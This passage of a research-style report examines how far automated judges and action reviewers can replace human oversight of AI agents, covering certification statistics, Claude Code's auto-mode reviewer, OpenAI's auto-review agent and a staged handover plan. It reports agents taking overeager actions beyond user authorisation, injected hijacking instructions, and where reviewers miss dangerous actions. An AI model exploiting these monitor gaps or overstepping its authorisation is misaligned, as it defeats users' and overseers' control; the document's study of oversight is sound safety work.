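However, resampling can't produce a mistake that isn't in the calibration data. If none of the rejected runs happened to be a success, the measured error is zero in every resample, even if there were very few runs. This may be how the smallest collection got a certificate for 61.9% of its runs from only seven tasks. Gan and colleagues don't rely on that figure.

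Stricter methods avoid this problem but certified nothing on any of the seven collections. One of them uses a single run from each task. With 40 thresholds and a 10% budget, it needs at least 64 rejected runs without a mistake, since $0.9^{64} \approx 0.05/40$. The realistic web test had only 68 tasks, and about a quarter of its runs were successes that the judge shouldn't reject. A developer who wants the stronger guarantee therefore needs hundreds of different tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks won't help.

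All these methods also assume that future tasks and agents resemble those in the calibration data, so their guarantees may not hold for agents released after calibration.

### Which mistakes the budget covers

The certificates in the table limit how often the judge rejects good work. They don't limit how often it passes bad work. Suppose 1,000 runs arrive from the realistic websites, and the rates from the test still hold:

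- 260 runs succeeded and 740 failed.
- The judge rejects 585 automatically. At the measured error rate of 2.7%, about 16 of these were successes.
- People read the other 415, which include 244 successes and 171 failures.
- At six minutes each, this takes 41.5 hours instead of 100.

The 10% error budget would have allowed 58 wrong rejections, more than a fifth of all the successful runs. A team that wanted to lose no more than 5% of its successful runs would need a smaller budget.

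In this example, a person still reads every run before it counts as a success. Automatic passes were much harder to certify. When Gan and colleagues allowed up to 10% of the runs passed by the judge to be failures, they could not certify automatic passes on any collection. When they allowed up to 20%, they could certify them only for tool use, where the judge could pass 27% of the runs. In a queue of 1,000, it would pass 270 without human review, and up to 54 of those could be failures.

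Even a certificate covering the work a model passes would be of little use when harm is rare, because a model that allows everything would stay well within a 10% error budget. A safety overseer instead needs a limit on its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it allows, and testing whether it meets that limit takes many harmful cases.

### Estimating the saving beforehand

Two numbers predicted certified coverage well in this study. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that succeed and $A$ is the untrained judge's AUROC, then

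$$\text{coverage} \approx 1.08\,(1-\pi)(2A-1) - 0.05.$$

The realistic websites have $\pi = 0.26$ and $A = 0.897$, so the formula gives 58%. A team could label a few hundred runs, score them with an untrained model and estimate the saving roughly before doing any training. When Gan and colleagues left out each collection in turn and predicted it from the other six, the formula explained 96% of the variation. However, seven collections are very few for fitting a formula, and two of them had too few tasks for a reliable certificate.

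According to the formula, automatic rejection saves less work as agents improve. If the web agents succeeded 60% of the time and the judge's AUROC stayed the same, predicted coverage would fall from 58% to about 29%, because there would be fewer failures to reject. Most of the remaining work would be confirming successes, the part the study mostly failed to certify.

A stronger judge doesn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol certified 70.4% of the realistic web runs, more than the small trained judge, but none of the tool-use runs. Too many successful tool-use runs were among those it scored lowest. Adjusting its probabilities wouldn't change this, because the certificate depends only on how the judge ranks the runs.

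### Certifying agreement with people

The judges in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) choose the better of two answers. The paper's guarantee covers how often their choices match the majority of human annotators, but not whether the majority is right.

One method puts recorded human decisions in the prompt, without any training. On a dataset of summaries, the model sees five choices by one annotator and then judges a new pair. It then judges the same pair using examples from each of four other annotators. If these simulated annotators disagree, the model's confidence is low. On another dataset, the method cut the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to 10.

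The cheapest model judges each case first and passes it to a stronger one if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains. On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system decided 63.2% of the cases, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions. The system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, which is about the guaranteed rate. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

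Leaving a margin for chance made a large difference. When Jung and colleagues instead chose the threshold that just met the target on 500 calibration examples, with GPT-4 as the judge, this met the target on new cases in only 54.4% of the splits.

Annotators disagreed more often about the cases on which the system abstained. On average, 81.5% of them sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the system decided. If only one person reviews an uncertain case, they may therefore give an answer that the next person would reject. Such cases need at least two reviewers when the decision matters.

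When Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, it still met its target more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging for ordinary changes of model, but it doesn't cover an agent that has learned to exploit the judge. The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent, as does the similar guarantee that *SCOPE* (2026) adds to existing judges. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated chatbot questions but much less so for 40 attempts at the same terminal task.

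### Replacing the user's approval

Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a risky command. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a model that answers in the user's place.

The reviewer in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written rules about what to block. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into allowing something. A quick filter first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. A slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

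| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The slower check removed most of the false alarms but also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

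When the filter flags an action and the slower check clears it, the action goes ahead. Selective automation would send such disagreements to a person. That would catch more mistakes if the person were careful, but it would add about 800 prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions.

Anthropic used human decisions here as test data. The 52 real overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later, and Anthropic doesn't describe training the reviewer on such records. It did use these 52 cases to tune the quick filter, so the true miss rates may be higher than the measured ones. The sample is also small, and a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

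Ordinary approval logs would make poor training data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for permission. Only 13.6% of them refused it, so a model that imitated them perfectly would approve most dangerous commands. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

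The testers weren't working on their own code, and they may have taken more care with something to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The figures come from the company that sells the product. Even so, the difference is very large, and adding the testers' decisions to the reviewer's would have caught only six more commands. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. If users reject plans after real thought, decisions about plans may be better demonstrations to record.

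Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. According to company figures cited in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it examined and still caught 90.3% of overeager ones. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the companies used different tests.

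*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenAI reviewer as a separate agent that steps in when the coding agent tries to act outside its sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that it can approve high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. According to OpenAI's documentation, the coding agent must find a safer way or ask the user after a refusal.

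Repeated attempts at the same test can also make these reviewers look more reliable. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, and the testers ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, each model's true rate of successful hijacking would probably be below about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

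Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The legal duty

Developers can't always choose how much oversight to keep. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

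The duty doesn't cover every agent, and it probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding assistant. But the act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, so the duty can apply to automated essay scoring. Because the article refers to natural persons, an automated overseer probably can't satisfy the duty alone. The act takes effect in stages, so developers need to check when the duty starts for their kind of system.

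### Handing over in stages

A cautious handover could go like this:

1. Run the model in shadow. People decide every case as before, without seeing the model's verdicts, and software records both. Another person settles the disagreements. Planted flaws show how many mistakes both the people and the model miss.
2. Set separate budgets for rejecting good work and passing bad work. Choose the thresholds on some tasks and check them on others.
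3. Hand over the decisions where mistakes do least harm. For a judge, this may mean rejecting obvious failures. For an intervention model, it may mean allowing actions that only read files the user has already shared.
4. Send uncertain cases to people, and decide beforehand what happens when nobody is available.
5. Have people check a random sample of the automatic decisions, again without seeing the verdicts.
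6. Return to shadow running whenever the agent, the evaluator or the tools change, and record new human decisions.

For the fourth step, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. This limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around the reviewer. But the safety of handing a case back depends on how carefully the user reviews it, and the user may be as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

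The random checks in the fifth step need a rule for how many mistakes are too many. Suppose a team handles 1,000 web runs a week, the judge rejects 585 of them, and people check 100 of those rejections. The team stops automatic rejection if at least eight were wrong. If the true error rate is 3%, the team has about a 1% chance of stopping unnecessarily in a given week. If the rate has risen to 10%, the team has a 79% chance of stopping in the first week and a 96% chance of stopping within two. This assumes that the 100 runs come from different tasks. Checking them takes ten hours, which reduces the weekly saving from 58.5 hours to 48.5.

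Using the judge's own confident decisions as labels takes less time than making new human recordings, but repeating the process can reduce certified coverage. Gan and colleagues added automatically rejected runs to the training data as failures. This worked reasonably well for one round. After a second round on the realistic websites, certified coverage fell from 58.5% to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of the new labels were wrong. They explain that the added data contained only failures, and only ones the judge already recognised easily. New human recordings should therefore include successes and uncertain cases.

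The team should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the handover, while nobody depends on the savings yet. A failed random check is one condition, and a single serious miss should be another, even if the average error rate still looks good. An unexplained change in how many cases the model sends to people also justifies a pause, because even before anyone has labelled the new cases, it can show that they differ from earlier ones.

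To withdraw the model, a team needs enough reviewers as well as rules. In the example, people spend 51.5 hours a week on uncertain cases and random checks, but they would need 100 hours without the model. If the team has moved half its reviewers to other work, it can't review everything, and it will be under pressure to keep using a model it no longer trusts. It should either keep enough trained reviewers available or give somebody the authority to run fewer agents until people can catch up.
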